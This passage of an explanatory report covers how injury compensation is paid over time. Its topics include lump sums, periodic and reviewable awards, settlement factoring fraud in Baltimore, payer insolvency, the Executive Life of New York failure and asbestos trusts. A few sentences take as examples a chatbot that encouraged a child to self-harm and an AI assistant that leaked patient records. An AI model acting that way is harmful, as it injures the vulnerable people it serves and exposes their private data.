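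Access Funding maintained that it had done nothing wrong because the sales were voluntary, fully disclosed and approved by a court, according to the ABA Journal's *State AG sues companies that bought structured settlements from lead-paint victims*. But a Baltimore court later convicted the company's chief operating officer, its lawyer and Smith of running a theft scheme. The Maryland Attorney General's *Former Access Funding Chief Operating Officer and Two Lawyers Convicted of Theft* (2022) reports that the case covered 94 victims, some of whom had received as little as 8 cents per dollar of present value. The three had made false statements to the courts about the advice, or caused others to make them, and Smith had secretly received kickbacks.

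The victims have found it hard to get their money back. The Court of Appeals of Maryland's *Crystal Linton, et al. v. Consumer Protection Division* (2020) rejected a $1.1 million class settlement, of which $330,000 would have gone to the victims' lawyers. The settlement would have paid the victims about 4% of the value of the payments they had sold, and given Access Funding anything that state or federal agencies later recovered for them. A lower court had approved the deal because the company apparently had few assets apart from its insurance and had resold most of the payments.

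The CFPB, the federal consumer finance agency, announced a proposed order under which the company and two executives would give up $40,000 and pay a $10,000 penalty. The order would also make victims eligible for money from the agency's penalty fund. The $50,000 total is less than 1% of the company's $7.5 million in purchases, and an even smaller share of the value of what it bought.

A court can also cancel its approval. The National Law Review's *Florida Court Vacates Transfer Order and Nullifies Factoring Company's Attempts to Circumvent* describes a judge who did this in 2013, more than two years after the original order. But if the factoring company has resold the payments, an investor who bought them may also claim them.

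### What a judge can find out

When judges refused lump sums to Healy and the widow bound for Iowa, an employer or insurer had argued against the request. Usually nobody opposes the request at a factoring hearing, because the buyer and the seller both ask for approval and the life insurer owes the same amount whoever receives it. In Baltimore's cases, the judge relied on papers from the buyer and a letter from an adviser whom the buyer was secretly paying.

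Because the company's side had deceived the courts, these cases say little about how well approval works when the papers are honest.

The 84% approval rate does not settle the matter either, because nobody knows how many of the sales an informed judge would have refused, or how many worse offers buyers would have made if no hearing were required.

Maryland has since given its judges more to check. The Maryland Statutes (2022) require a sale to be necessary, reasonable "and" appropriate, where the earlier law said "or", and to be in the recipient's best interest. The judge must also find the terms fair after considering the discount rate and the difference between the cash offered and the payments' present value. This is an improvement because a judge who sees $12,116 next to $56,344 can recognize a bad price without knowing anything about the adviser.

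*I Believe John Oliver Was Too Kind to 'Cash Now' Predators* (Beaver, 2026), a lawyer's opinion column, argues that current laws largely fail to protect accident victims from companies that buy their settlement payments, and that selling is almost always a bad financial decision.

Refusing a sale does not remove the need for cash. Healy was still short of money and had a sick daughter after the court ruled against her. A recipient who cannot commute or sell may borrow at a high rate or go without treatment. Letting the insurer buy back some payments at a rate set by law would be much cheaper for recipients than selling to a company like Access Funding, though Congress would have to change the tax rules first. Buybacks would probably also lead more people to cash out, as Oregon's experience with commutation suggests.

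At the 6.5% that the investor accepted on S.K.'s payments, the twins might have received nearly twice as much cash, but they would still have reached 21 with no monthly income from their settlements.

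## Changing the award as the injury develops

The twins in Baltimore lost their income by selling their payments. Recipients who keep their payments can still run short if a prediction of their needs made years earlier turns out to be wrong.

### What a single forecast gets wrong

To set a lump sum, a court has to predict how long the person will live, how the injury will develop, what care will cost, how fast prices will rise and what the money will earn. Cropper and Wass (2009), in *Periodical payments awards and the transfer of risk*, call the result of the usual British calculation a "rough and ready" estimate.

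Even a good estimate of life expectancy is wrong for almost everyone. Lewis cites the example of a 40-year-old woman who can expect to live another 47 years. Her chance of dying at 87 is only 3%.

Averages also work badly for complications that may never happen. The Irish Law Reform Commission gives the example of epilepsy. Suppose ten people with head injuries each have a 10% chance of developing it, at a cost of $400,000. If a court adds $40,000 to each award and one of the ten develops epilepsy, the total is right, but that person is $360,000 short and the other nine each have $40,000 they did not need.

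The cost of care is hard to predict because most of it is wages, which usually rise faster than prices. Lewis explains that if care costs outpace prices by 2% a year, payments that only keep up with prices will cover two-thirds of the care after 20 years and half after 35. One British claimant, Beattie, had an annuity that rose by 35% between 1992 and 2004, while his care costs rose by 60%. If the annuity paid for all his care in 1992, it paid for about 84% in 2004.

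Beattie's periodic payments still depended on an old forecast. American structured settlements usually have the same weakness because, as LSU Law explains, they keep the lump-sum calculation and only pay the money out more slowly.

Lewis calls this a "top down" approach, because the lawyers first agree on a lump sum and then see what income it will buy. If a recipient needs $50,000 a year for 30 years but the two sides compromise on $700,000, that buys only about $35,700 a year at 3%.

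The drafters of the American model law of 1980 considered letting courts reopen periodic awards. According to Veitch, they dropped the clause in 1978 after critics objected that it would cause problems for insurers and delay rehabilitation. It would also be hard to prove that the original injury had caused a later change. By 1996, however, Kansas, Louisiana and New Mexico had laws that allowed review.

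### Reopening an award

Workers' compensation has long been more flexible than tort. Many compensation laws let a board or court reopen an award if the worker's capacity for work changes, though often only within a time limit. But a worker who accepts a lump-sum settlement usually gives up the right to have the award reopened, and most of the serious claims in the United States end in such settlements.

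Under New Zealand's accident scheme, which replaced injury lawsuits in 1974, earnings-related payments for permanent injuries could increase if the person's condition worsened but could not fall if it improved, according to the Law Reform Commission. Critics found this unusual rule too generous, but it meant that nobody lost money by getting better.

Some Australian courts can also review payments in tort cases. Since 1966, Western Australia has allowed reviewable periodic payments for people hurt in motor accidents, and either side can ask for a change at any time. Courts made only 33 such orders in the first 15 years.

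In 1981 Heenan, a judge there, suggested that people disliked periodic payment orders because litigation might never end. In the case before him, he refused periodic payments for lost earnings but ordered them for nursing and domestic help. According to Veitch, Heenan thought care costs required no speculation and would be easy to vary sensibly.

South Australian courts could instead decide who was at fault, order interim payments and postpone the final assessment until the injury had stabilized. This replaced some guesswork with evidence, but Veitch found that cases still took between two and ten years from accident to hearing.

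Britain introduced a narrower option, provisional damages, in 1985. The claimant receives a lump sum that excludes compensation for a specified risk, and can return to court once if it happens. In the epilepsy example, all ten people would receive $40,000 less at the start, and the one who developed epilepsy would later receive $400,000. The total cost would be the same, but the $400,000 would go to the person who needed it.

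This works for epilepsy because a doctor can say whether someone has it, but it works less well for gradual decline. In a 1991 case that the Law Reform Commission quotes, the judge wanted a "clear-cut event" and did not think worsening arthritis qualified. A child who slowly falls behind at school after a chatbot encouraged self-harm might have the same difficulty.

British claimants rarely use provisional damages. Lewis counted 450 orders among about two million injury cases settled in the three years from 2000, or roughly one in 4,400. Claimants threatened to seek an order somewhat more often, because insurers would pay a larger lump sum to end the claim.

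### Periodical payment orders in Britain

Since April 2005, the Courts Act 2003 has required judges to consider a periodical payments order whenever a claim includes future financial loss. A judge can impose one even if both sides object. Compensation for past losses and pain still comes as a lump sum unless the parties agree otherwise.

For these orders, the judge works from the "bottom up", starting with what the person needs each year. The payer bears the risk that estimates of life expectancy or investment returns are wrong.

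A yearly income is not always better for the recipient. If someone was half to blame for an accident, the court halves the damages, and yearly payments of half the cost of nursing may not buy adequate care. Lewis suggests that a lump sum might then be preferable, because it could pay for proper care until it ran out.

A judge can order periodic payments only if they are "reasonably secure". Government and health service bodies meet this test, as do insurers covered by a national compensation scheme. Other defendants, including companies that insure themselves, can meet it by buying an annuity from a life insurer that is also covered.

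In a case settled in 2008, the defendant's insurer was a Lloyd's syndicate that did not meet the test. Lewis reports that the claimant instead accepted an annuity from a secure company. The annuity rose with prices but not with earnings, so the claimant also received £1 million to make up for this.

That link mattered so much because of a group of appeals known as *Thompstone*. The 2003 act normally ties payments to the Retail Prices Index, but lets a court choose something else. Litigation Letter's *Periodical payments* explains that the courts had already decided, in *Flora v Wakom*, that judges did not need exceptional circumstances to do so.

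One of the claimants in *Thompstone* was RH, a child with cerebral palsy. The hospital trust had admitted negligence in managing his birth (*RH (A Child) v University Hospitals Bristol NHS Foundation Trust*, High Court, 2013). He could need care for decades. The evidence in *Thompstone* showed that care workers' earnings rose 2.84% a year faster than prices between 1998 and 2005. At that rate, payments linked to prices would cover only half the cost of care after about 25 years.

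In 2008 the Court of Appeal approved linking payments for care to carers' earnings. The health service alone had 104 cases waiting for the decision.

The ruling shifts the cost of rising wages from recipients to payers. Actuarial Post's *Car Insurers sharp rise in PPO liabilities after ASHE data* reports that the usual benchmark for carers' pay rose 7.25% in one year, from £15.03 to £16.12 an hour. An insurer paying £100,000 a year for someone's care would owe £107,250 after that increase.

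Insurers could not easily pass this risk on. In Insurance Times' *The rise of periodic payment orders over Ogden lump sums*, a lawyer pointed out that insurers could buy annuities linked to prices, but none yet existed for orders linked to wages.

Even in large cases, most claimants take a lump sum. Among motor claims worth more than £1 million, the share that settled with a periodical payment order rose from 4.3% in 2022 to 9.9% in 2023, according to *Periodical Payment Orders Working Party Update Dec 2024* (2024) from the IFoA, the British actuaries' professional body. The numbers are too small to tell whether this was more than ordinary variation, and no large claims under other liability insurance settled this way in 2023.

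One reason is that when both sides want a lump sum, they can settle for one. Claimants can also threaten the other side with an uncertain lifetime debt to get a larger lump sum, as they did with provisional damages.

### When a British order can change

A periodical payments order adjusts automatically to inflation and a long life. It does not usually adjust to the person's health. *The Damages (Variation of Periodical Payments) Order 2005* (2005) allows this only if the original order says so, and sets strict conditions:

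- the original order must specify the disease, serious deterioration or significant improvement that could justify a change;
- each side can apply only once for each specified change;
- the applicant normally needs the court's permission;
- the applicant must show that the change has happened and has raised or lowered the person's financial loss.

If the application succeeds, the court can alter the yearly payments and add a lump sum. The court sets the original payments on the assumption that the specified change will not happen, so the payer does not pay for the same risk twice.

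Hansard (2004) records a minister telling the House of Lords that defendants, as well as claimants, would be able to apply to change an award. The defendant used this power in *Martin v Salford Royal NHS Foundation Trust* (2022). The claimant needed carers at home, and experts expected her to eventually get worse and move into a nursing home. Kennedys' *Lowering periodical payment orders*, a law firm's guide for insurers, explains that the nursing home would be cheaper. The court therefore agreed that the defendant could later ask to pay less if her health declined.

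Changes in family life are not grounds for review. According to the claimant lawyers' association APIL, a government proposal would also have allowed review in exceptional life-changing circumstances, but ministers dropped this part. If an injured woman's husband provides her with unpaid care and dies unexpectedly, she cannot ask for more money to replace that care. She has to rely on whatever lump sum the judge set aside for emergencies.

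A judge can also order the payments to rise or fall on fixed dates, for example when a child is likely to leave home and need paid carers. This avoids another hearing but still relies on a forecast, because the new amount applies even if the child stays at home.

The parties can agree on more flexible terms than a judge could impose. In *AA v CC*, a 2013 case, the claimant had a brain injury and needed someone to manage his money. The defendant agreed to pay for this, to stop if the claimant regained the ability to manage his own money, and to start again if he lost it. Kennedys notes that the court could approve the agreement, although it could not have ordered the payments to stop and restart.

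The main arrangements place the risk of a bad forecast on different people:

| What the forecast gets wrong | Lump sum | US structured settlement for life | British periodical payments order for life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life | Recipient | Life insurer | Payer |
| Investment return | Recipient | Life insurer | Payer |
| Prices | Recipient | Recipient, beyond any increases in the contract | Payer |
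| Carers' wages | Recipient | Recipient, beyond any increases in the contract | Payer, if the order follows wages |
| Course of the injury | Recipient, unless damages are provisional | Recipient | Recipient, unless the order specifies the change |

### Why Ireland and Canada held back

The Law Reform Commission set out the case for reviewable payments in 1996. Supporters argued that only a court able to revisit the case could fully correct the errors of a lump sum.

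The commission nevertheless recommended against review. It thought that recipients would have less reason to recover if their payments could fall, that insurers would struggle to set premiums, and that further hearings would be expensive. It instead recommended voluntary structured settlements and provisional awards for specified risks.

Canadian courts had already considered a real example, which the Supreme Court of Canada described in *Watkins v. Olafson* (1989). Donald Watkins became quadriplegic when the van he was riding in crashed on a stretch of highway under construction. The trial judge awarded him a lump sum that included the cost of care at home. Manitoba's appeal court ordered the province to pay him $3,000 a month for care instead, adjusted for inflation, minus the value of any care the government provided.

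The appeal court had also assumed that Watkins would live in cheaper, government-subsidized accommodation, so the change concerned both how much care he should get and how to pay for it.

The Supreme Court of Canada largely restored the trial judge's award and gave him $2,075,632.56. Justice McLachlin, writing for the court, recognized the drawbacks of lump sums but said that "major revisions of the law are best left to the Legislature". Courts usually change the law in small steps, and reviewable payments would need rules about who could ask for a change, how often, and with what evidence.

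Security was another problem. Even the province might later restrict Watkins's right to the money, and it was unclear what a judge could do if a private defendant refused to provide security or could not afford it.

McLachlin also worried that reviewable payments would force the two sides to stay in contact for the rest of the injured person's life. People choose to marry or sign a contract, but an accident brings strangers together through "a momentary lapse of attention".

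This decision was about who should change the law, so it is only weak evidence against reviewable payments. A legislature could write the rules that the court lacked, as Parliament later did in Britain.

### Risk and the reason to recover

Veitch found hardly anyone willing to defend the lump sum. One exception was Samuel Rea, whose 1981 article compared lump-sum and periodic damages. The economic argument for a lump sum rests on a tradeoff between the value of insurance and its effect on people's behavior. It does not depend on an injured person's supposed right to squander the money, though Veitch also cites Rea in connection with that right.

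Suppose an injured person has an equal chance of needing $20,000 or $80,000 of care a year. A fixed award would pay $50,000 a year either way, while a reviewable award would pay the actual cost. An insurer with thousands of similar claims would pay about the same total under both, but the recipient would be much safer with the reviewable award, because a $30,000 shortfall would hurt them much more than a $30,000 surplus would help.

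A small company with a single claim cannot spread the risk this way, and neither could a small uninsured employer in 1911. Even a large insurer cannot spread the risk of a rise in carers' wages, because higher wages affect every claim at once.

Reviewing the award also changes how much the recipient gains by working. Suppose someone has lost a $50,000 salary but could now earn $20,000 in a part-time job. With a fixed payment of $50,000 a year, taking the job would raise their income to $70,000. If a court reduced the payment by one dollar for every dollar earned, their income would be $50,000 whether they worked or not.

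Paying only part of the loss restores some of the incentive to work. New Zealand's scheme normally paid 80% of lost earnings. Under that formula, the person would receive $40,000 without a job. With the part-time job, they would earn $20,000 and receive 80% of the remaining $30,000 loss, for a total of $44,000. The job would leave them only $4,000 better off, and someone who could not work at all would lose a fifth of their income.

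People also return to work for companionship, self-respect or the chance of a better job later. These calculations show that review weakens the financial incentive to return, but not how many people would stay at home as a result.

The prospect of a lump sum also gives the claimant a financial reason before trial to delay recovery and overstate the loss. The Law Reform Commission made a similar point about uncertain cases that take a long time to reach court. The incentive ends once the claimant has the money, whereas reviewable payments can prolong it for decades.

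The problem also depends on what triggers a change in payment. Recipients cannot influence carers' wages and have little control over whether they develop epilepsy, but they can influence their earnings much more easily. It therefore makes sense to adjust payments for inflation and specified medical events even if the award for lost earnings stays fixed. Heenan's order in Western Australia, with periodic payments for nursing but not for wages, fits this reasoning fairly well.

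### Whether continuing payment keeps the payer involved

A company that has paid a lump sum has no further financial stake in the injured person's recovery. Continuing payments might give it one, but only if they fall when the person gets better. Under a fixed pension, the company owes the same amount whether or not the person recovers. If the company pays the pension for life from its own funds, it saves money when the person dies early.

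Suppose a company owes $60,000 a year for 30 years of care, and $80,000 of rehabilitation would cut the cost of that care by $20,000 a year. At a 3% discount rate, the savings are worth about $392,000 today. If the company can have the payments reduced, it has a strong reason to pay for the rehabilitation.

A recipient with a lump sum has the same reason, because they would keep the savings. Involving the company helps mainly if the recipient has already spent the money or does not know the treatment exists.

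The company could also save $392,000 by convincing a court that the recipient needs less care, even if this is untrue. Hiring an investigator to follow the recipient would probably cost much less than $80,000. Lewis thought claimants would dislike the prospect of defendants spying on them to see whether they had recovered. The British limit of one application for each specified change at least prevents a payer from returning to court every year.

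Veitch's table of common arguments about periodic payments includes the argument for them that they encourage rehabilitation and the argument against them that they reduce the incentive for it. He called the question of whether the American model law would encourage rehabilitation "unanswerable".

Irish experience with workers' compensation suggests that the disputes can do harm. In 1965 the minister for social welfare, Kevin Boland, told parliament that the system left too much room for conflict between injured workers and their employers or insurers, and that this tended to "retard the workman's recovery". He was arguing for his own bill, which replaced employers' liability for compensation with social insurance, and the passage the Law Reform Commission quotes gives no figures.

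Payers may also try to end a continuing debt by offering a lump sum. The legal scholar John Fleming, whom Lewis quotes, found that private lump-sum deals in other countries had left their systems of periodic damages "but a hollow shell". A recipient who needs cash, or is tired of medical examinations, may accept less than the payments are worth.

Gordon Bale, a Canadian law professor, proposed a way to review payments without keeping the defendant involved. The court would assess damages once, and the defendant would pay them into a fund run by a workers' compensation board. The board would pay seriously injured people every month, raise the payments in line with industrial wages, and handle requests to change them. Veitch expected this to cost less than going back to court. The board would still have to check whether people had recovered, and the fund would need enough money to cover shortfalls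 from bad forecasts.

For harm caused by AI, continuing payments would encourage some kinds of repair more than others. If an AI assistant leaks a patient's records, a company that has to cover each year's fraud losses has a reason to warn banks and get copies taken down. But if a driverless car breaks someone's neck, fixing the software doesn't reduce that person's care costs. The company has a reason to fix it to avoid paying for future crashes, but it would have the same reason if it had paid the injured person a lump sum.

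A court can deal with this kind of repair more directly through an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. Courts can often combine injunctions with damages. A court could require a company to correct a fault, report further incidents or let an outside expert inspect its system, even if the company had paid every victim in full.

The British rules already separate record-keeping from payment. *The Damages (Variation of Periodical Payments) Order 2005* requires the court, the lawyers and any insurers to keep their files on an award that can change until the deadline for applying to change it or, if there is no deadline, until the claimant dies. The court's file includes the medical reports, so a judge can compare the claimant's later condition with the original evidence.

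A similar order could help the 13-year-old whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm. The court could award money now and order the developer to preserve the conversations until the child is an adult. If the developer might go out of business before then, the court could have someone else keep a copy.

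## Protecting future payments when the payer fails

A developer that has gone out of business can't preserve records or pay anyone. Henry Bullock asked the Chicago conference in 1910 how anyone could know that an employer would stay solvent for five years. Someone paralyzed at 25 may need the payer to stay solvent for fifty years.

### What a risky promise is worth

The earlier present value formula assumed that every payment would arrive. Suppose instead that the payer has a chance h of failing each year, and that the recipient gets nothing more once it fails. The chance that the payer is still there to make payment t is (1-h)^t, so the formula becomes

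PV = sum of C((1-h)/(1+r))^t, for t = 1 to n

At a 3% return, $50,000 a year for 30 years is worth about $980,000 today if the payer is certain to survive. If the payer has a 5% chance of failing each year, the same payments are worth about $541,000. The present value of the thirtieth payment falls from $20,600 to about $4,400, because the payer has only a 21% chance of lasting that long. The effect is the same as raising the discount rate from 3% to 8.4%.

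A bankruptcy may leave something for the recipient. The table shows the value of the promise if the recipient recovers a fixed share of everything still owed:

| Yearly chance of failure | Nothing recovered | 25% recovered | 50% recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $980,000 | $980,000 | $980,000 |
| 1% | $860,000 | $890,000 | $920,000 |
| 2% | $760,000 | $815,000 | $870,000 |
| 5% | $541,000 | $651,000 | $761,000 |
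| 10% | $340,000 | $500,000 | $660,000 |

If payers fail at a 5% rate and recipients recover nothing from those that fail, a recipient would do better on average with $700,000 in cash than with an unsecured promise worth $980,000 on paper.

These are averages, and a recipient's actual loss depends on whether and when the payer fails. If the payer fails after five payments, the recipient has received $250,000 and lost payments worth about $871,000. The formula also assumes that the payer's failure is unrelated to the injury. If the same product hurt ten thousand other people, their claims could bankrupt the payer, and each of them would then recover very little.

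### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance are too small to pay the damages it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied how this changes people's behavior before an accident. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost $100,000 the same as one that would cost $30,000, since they can't lose more than they have.

In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident and L is the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. But a risk-neutral injurer whose assets y are less than L will minimize x + p(x)y.

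Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets could cause $100 million of harm, and a $150,000 safety test would cut the chance of this from 2% to 1%. The test prevents $1 million of harm on average, so it is worth its price. But the firm can't pay more than $10 million, so the test reduces its expected liability by only $100,000, from $200,000 to $100,000, and the firm skips it.

The firm might behave better under a negligence rule. If the test counted as reasonable care, a firm that ran it would owe nothing even if an accident followed. It would save the whole $200,000, more than the test costs. Shavell found that the negligence rule helps in this way unless the injurer's assets are very low.

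Firms with few assets may also take on activities they should avoid altogether. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of harm.

Paying over time can create the same problem in a firm that is solvent today. A firm that could pay $980,000 now but has a 5% chance of failing each year expects to pay only $541,000 if it pays year by year. Its owners can also take profits out of the firm before the later payments are due.

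Such firms have little reason to insure voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of liability cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have had to bear. A legislature can make insurance compulsory, and *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines the effects. Without insurance, a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm faces an expected liability of $1,000. A compulsory $500,000 policy would cost $5,000, so the person would have to pay for more of the risk before starting the activity.

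The policy also gives the person more reason to be careful if the insurer can observe care and adjust the premium. Cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point then saves the person $500, compared with $100 for someone uninsured. If the insurer can't do this, the insured person has less reason to be careful than before. In the 1986 paper, a utility with $200 million and a compulsory $1 billion policy might skip inspections that don't affect its premium. Without the policy, it would at least risk losing its own $200 million.

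A legislature could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets before taking part, but this would exclude some firms that should be allowed in. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but has an expected loss of only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who had less than that but was willing to pay the full $100,000. In the 2005 model, the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm.

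These results come from models, so they show the direction of the incentives but not how much harm those incentives cause. They suggest that any safeguard should make the payer bear the cost early enough to have a reason to be careful, as well as getting the recipient paid.

### Setting the money aside at the time of the award

Washington's 1911 law required a reserve for each pension. Whenever a worker died or became permanently and totally disabled, the state treasurer took a sum from the accident fund, which held employers' premiums, and invested it for that case. The monthly payments came out of this sum and its earnings. The accident fund covered any shortfall and got back any surplus.

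The reserves were too small for the larger pensions. The Washington State Legislature assumed that $20 a month for a 30-year-old was worth $4,000, and capped every reserve at that amount. On the same assumption, the $25 a month due to a disabled worker with a wife and no young children needed $5,000, so the other $1,000 would have to come from later premiums. The legislature kept the cap in *Amending Industrial Insurance Act* (1913). Its *Medical Aid and Compensation to Injured Workmen* (1917) replaced the cap with annuity tables assuming 4% interest, and required the insurance commissioner to check every year that the reserves still covered the pensions.

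The 1917 act also made it harder for employers to avoid paying their premiums. If an employer defaulted after a demand for payment, the state added a 25% penalty and could require a bond. An employer that refused to provide the bond could not sell its plant, and a court could order it to stop all hazardous work.

Each class of industry had to pay for its own accidents. If a class ran a deficit, its employers made it up the following year. That did not help when the whole class was short of money, as happened in *Lassiter v. Department of Labor & Industries* (Washington Supreme Court, 1940).

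Tom Lassiter died in July 1937 while working as a pulpwood cutter. His trade belonged to class 50-3, which the state had set up in May 1934 and which became insolvent that October. In January 1938 the state awarded his widow, Anna, a monthly pension. The department had to borrow the $3,807.72 reserve for her pension from the solvent classes. In July 1939 the attorney general advised that this had been a mistake. The next month Anna received a $35 state warrant, a kind of check, stamped "Not Payable—Lack of Funds". On the back was an instruction for her husband's employer to pay it, but the employer refused.

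The court ruled for her, five to four. Justice Geraghty wrote that "there can be no pension award without a reserve" and that the department could not take the capital back. He saw no difference in principle, as far as her rights were concerned, between giving her a lump sum and setting aside the same amount to pay her monthly.

A cordwood cutter in the same class had no reserve, because his disability was only temporary, and his employer was insolvent. In the Washington Supreme Court's *Campbell v. Department of Labor & Industries* (1940), the same five judges ordered the state to pay him too, reasoning that all industries shared one accident fund. Justice Steinert, dissenting, warned that if the fund kept paying for insolvent classes, there would eventually not be enough money for other injured workers. Geraghty answered that the department could raise premiums or merge classes before that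 happened.

Lassiter's pension was safe from the failure of her husband's industry only because other industries had money to lend. If every class had been insolvent in 1938, the department would have had no money to put in her reserve.

### Cash when the employer sells up

New Jersey allows commutation when an employer has disposed of most of its business or assets. H. V. Mercer suggested something similar in 1910 for firms that wanted to close. The New Jersey Revised Statutes let either side apply, so an employer that is winding up can also use the rule to clear its debts. At the statute's 5% simple interest, thirty yearly payments of $50,000 would convert to a lump sum of about $901,000, which is much better than an unsecured promise worth $541,000.

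But the recipient has to learn of the sale and get an order while the employer still has the proceeds. A firm that sells its factory in March and pays its shareholders in April may have nothing left by June. The rule also doesn't apply when a firm slowly loses money without selling anything. Under New York's 1910 rule, a worker could sue for a lump sum after a missed payment, which would often have come even later than a sale.

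### A guarantee fund

By 1913, some reformers wanted a fund that would pay whenever an employer or its insurer could not. *Report Submitted by Prof. Samuel McCune Lindsay* (Lindsay, 1913), which set out standards for a model compensation law, includes a detailed plan for one. The report, dated October 17, 1913, is in the papers of the social reformer Jane Addams.

Under the plan, every employer would have to buy insurance or satisfy a state board that it could self-insure. Only an employer with at least 1,000 workers could self-insure, and someone in its management would have to give a bond. A State Guarantee Fund would pay the worker if the employer was uninsured, if a self-insured employer became insolvent, or if an insurance company failed.

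The fund would then seek the money from the employer or insurer. For a death or permanent disability, it could claim what it had already paid plus the present value of all future payments, discounted at 4%. The worker would keep receiving periodic payments while the fund tried to collect a lump sum, without having to wait for the bankruptcy to end.

Lindsay wanted the fund's claim to rank ahead of all the employer's other debts except taxes, wages and earlier liens. A bank that had already lent against the factory would therefore be paid before the fund. In 1910, Wisconsin's commission had considered giving workers a lien but left open whether that lien would outrank earlier ones.

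The plan's weak point was that the fund's income did not depend on how many employers were likely to fail. The money would come from penalties, $1,000 for each worker who died without dependents, and some payments that recipients forfeited by going to prison or refusing a medical examination. Paying one worker the maximum of $18 a week for 30 years would take about $16,000 at 4% interest, or the money from sixteen deaths of workers without dependents. The plan nevertheless let the board spend some of the fund on preventing accidents if it grew too large.

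### When the insurer fails

A structured settlement leaves the recipient depending on a life insurer instead of the defendant. Life insurers can fail too, as Executive Life Insurance Company of New York did.

New York's insurance regulator took control of Executive Life of New York in April 1991. *Executive Life Insurance Company of New York*, an account by NOLHGA, the national organization of state guaranty associations, explains that the company sold off many of the policies that customers could cash in. Most of the remaining policies were structured settlement annuities, which recipients could not cash in. Many of these annuities had payments due in the second half of this century.

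For two decades the regulator paid everyone in full while the company's finances worsened. ThinkAdvisor's *Insurers to Protect Executive Life of New York Annuitants* (2007) reported that the money might run out in 12 to 15 years. Insurers and guaranty funds had agreed to contribute $750 million immediately and $2 billion later, which should have been enough to pay every recipient in full, but the agreement never took legal effect.

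In *Matter of Executive Life Ins. Co. of N.Y.* (2012), the New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, declared the company insolvent, with liabilities about $1.5 billion greater than its assets. Under the liquidation plan described in the decision, the company's own assets covered about a third of the value of each annuity. State guaranty associations, which protect residents when an insurer fails, would then add money up to a limit set by each state's law. Even with that money, 15% of the roughly 10,000 recipients would get less than full value.

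Suppose a state's limit was $500,000. Three recipients might then fare as follows:

| Value of the annuity | From the company's assets | From the guaranty association | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | 100% |
| $1.2 million | $400,000 | $100,000 | 42% |
| $3 million | $1 million | $0 | 33% |

The limits therefore most hurt people with large annuities, who were probably among the most badly injured. Dixon (2013) reported in *Executive Life Lawsuit Continues* that one lawyer's clients had received letters announcing cuts of up to two-thirds. Coverage also depended on where people lived, because one state's association could not pay another state's residents, and some recipients had no association to cover them.

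Other life insurers volunteered $71 million for the people facing cuts and another $100 million for a hardship fund. The judge thought it would be illegal to divide the company's assets according to need, but the hardship fund could take need into account. Several liability insurers, including Travelers, also promised to cover any shortfall on annuities they had bought for injured people. The judge did not say whether they were legally required to, though a qualified assignment would normally have released them from that obligation.

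People who had sold their settlement payments to J.G. Wentworth, a company that buys such payments, fared surprisingly well. J.G. Wentworth promised not to seek money back from them, so they kept their cash and the company took the loss.

According to *ELNY Restructuring Agreement Closes, Shortfall Finalizations Near* (O'Driscoll and Miller, 2013), the cuts began in August 2013 and affected about 1,500 annuities. A nonprofit insurer formed by the guaranty associations had paid out more than $1.1 billion by June 2026. Pacific Life took over the remaining annuities on July 1, 2026, without changing the benefits, so the cuts presumably continue.

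One failure is little evidence of how often life insurers fail, but it does show that a recipient with a large annuity is safer if several insurers each provide part of it. If each part is below the state's limit, the recipient may lose nothing if one insurer fails.

### A trust for people who are not yet ill

An annuity needs a known recipient, but when Johns-Manville, a dominant American producer of asbestos, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, many of the people its products would make ill were not yet sick. In 1988, its bankruptcy plan created a trust with about $2.2 billion to pay both existing and future victims.

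The planners expected 83,000 to 100,000 claims over the trust's whole life and thought it could pay them all in full. More than 100,000 arrived within a year. Lederer (2005), in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*, the trust's chief financial officer, told the US Senate how it had responded:

| Period | Share of a claim's full value that the trust paid |
|---|---|
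| 1988 to 1990 | 100% |
| 1990 to 1995 | Nothing, except in cases of severe illness or financial hardship |
| 1995 to 2000 | 10% |
| Claims filed after about October 2000 | 5%, still under review in late 2005 |

For mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, the trust's standard value was $200,000, so a claimant received $20,000 at the 10% rate. In 2002 the trust raised the standard value to $350,000, but at the 5% rate a claimant received only $17,500.

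Claimants and trustees worked out the 10% plan in a class action, *In Re Joint E. & S. Dist. Asbestos Litigation* (U.S. District Court, 1995). Two of the five named plaintiffs represented the estates of people who had died.

In 2001 the trust's consultants produced eight forecasts of future claims, ranging from 748,000 to 2,685,000. The forecast closest to the average had only about a 17% chance of being right. Cancer claims were easier to predict because cancer depends on how much asbestos people breathed in. By 2005, cancer claims were 77% above the 1993 forecast but only 8% below the 2001 forecast. Other claims, which depended more on lawyers, screening programs and the trust's own rules, had run 163% above the 1993 forecast.

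In the first forecast, made in 1983, Alexander Walker predicted about 45,000 claims by 2009 but warned that there could be over 600,000 if people with only slight changes on their x-rays also filed. Those people did file, and about 573,000 claims for conditions other than cancer had arrived by 2005. Lederer concluded that extreme possibilities deserved more attention.

The trust has lasted, and Motley Rice, a law firm that represents asbestos victims, puts its payments as of 2026 at over $5 billion to more than a million claimants, an average of roughly $5,000 each. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, counted 60 such asbestos trusts in 2011, set up with about $37 billion in total. Another of them, the Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust (2023), cut its payment from 8% of a claim's value to 7% in June 2023.

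A trust with a fixed sum can protect later claimants only by paying earlier ones less. The Manville trust first cut payments within two years, while Executive Life's regulator waited twenty. The delay benefited people whose payments were due before 2013 but left less for children whose largest payments were due when they grew up.

### Public backing

A government can also promise to pay if a company fails, as the United States does for coal miners with black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. Mine operators are liable for a disabled miner's benefits and must guarantee payment, but the Labor Department lets some insure themselves. When an operator cannot pay, the federal Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays the benefits.

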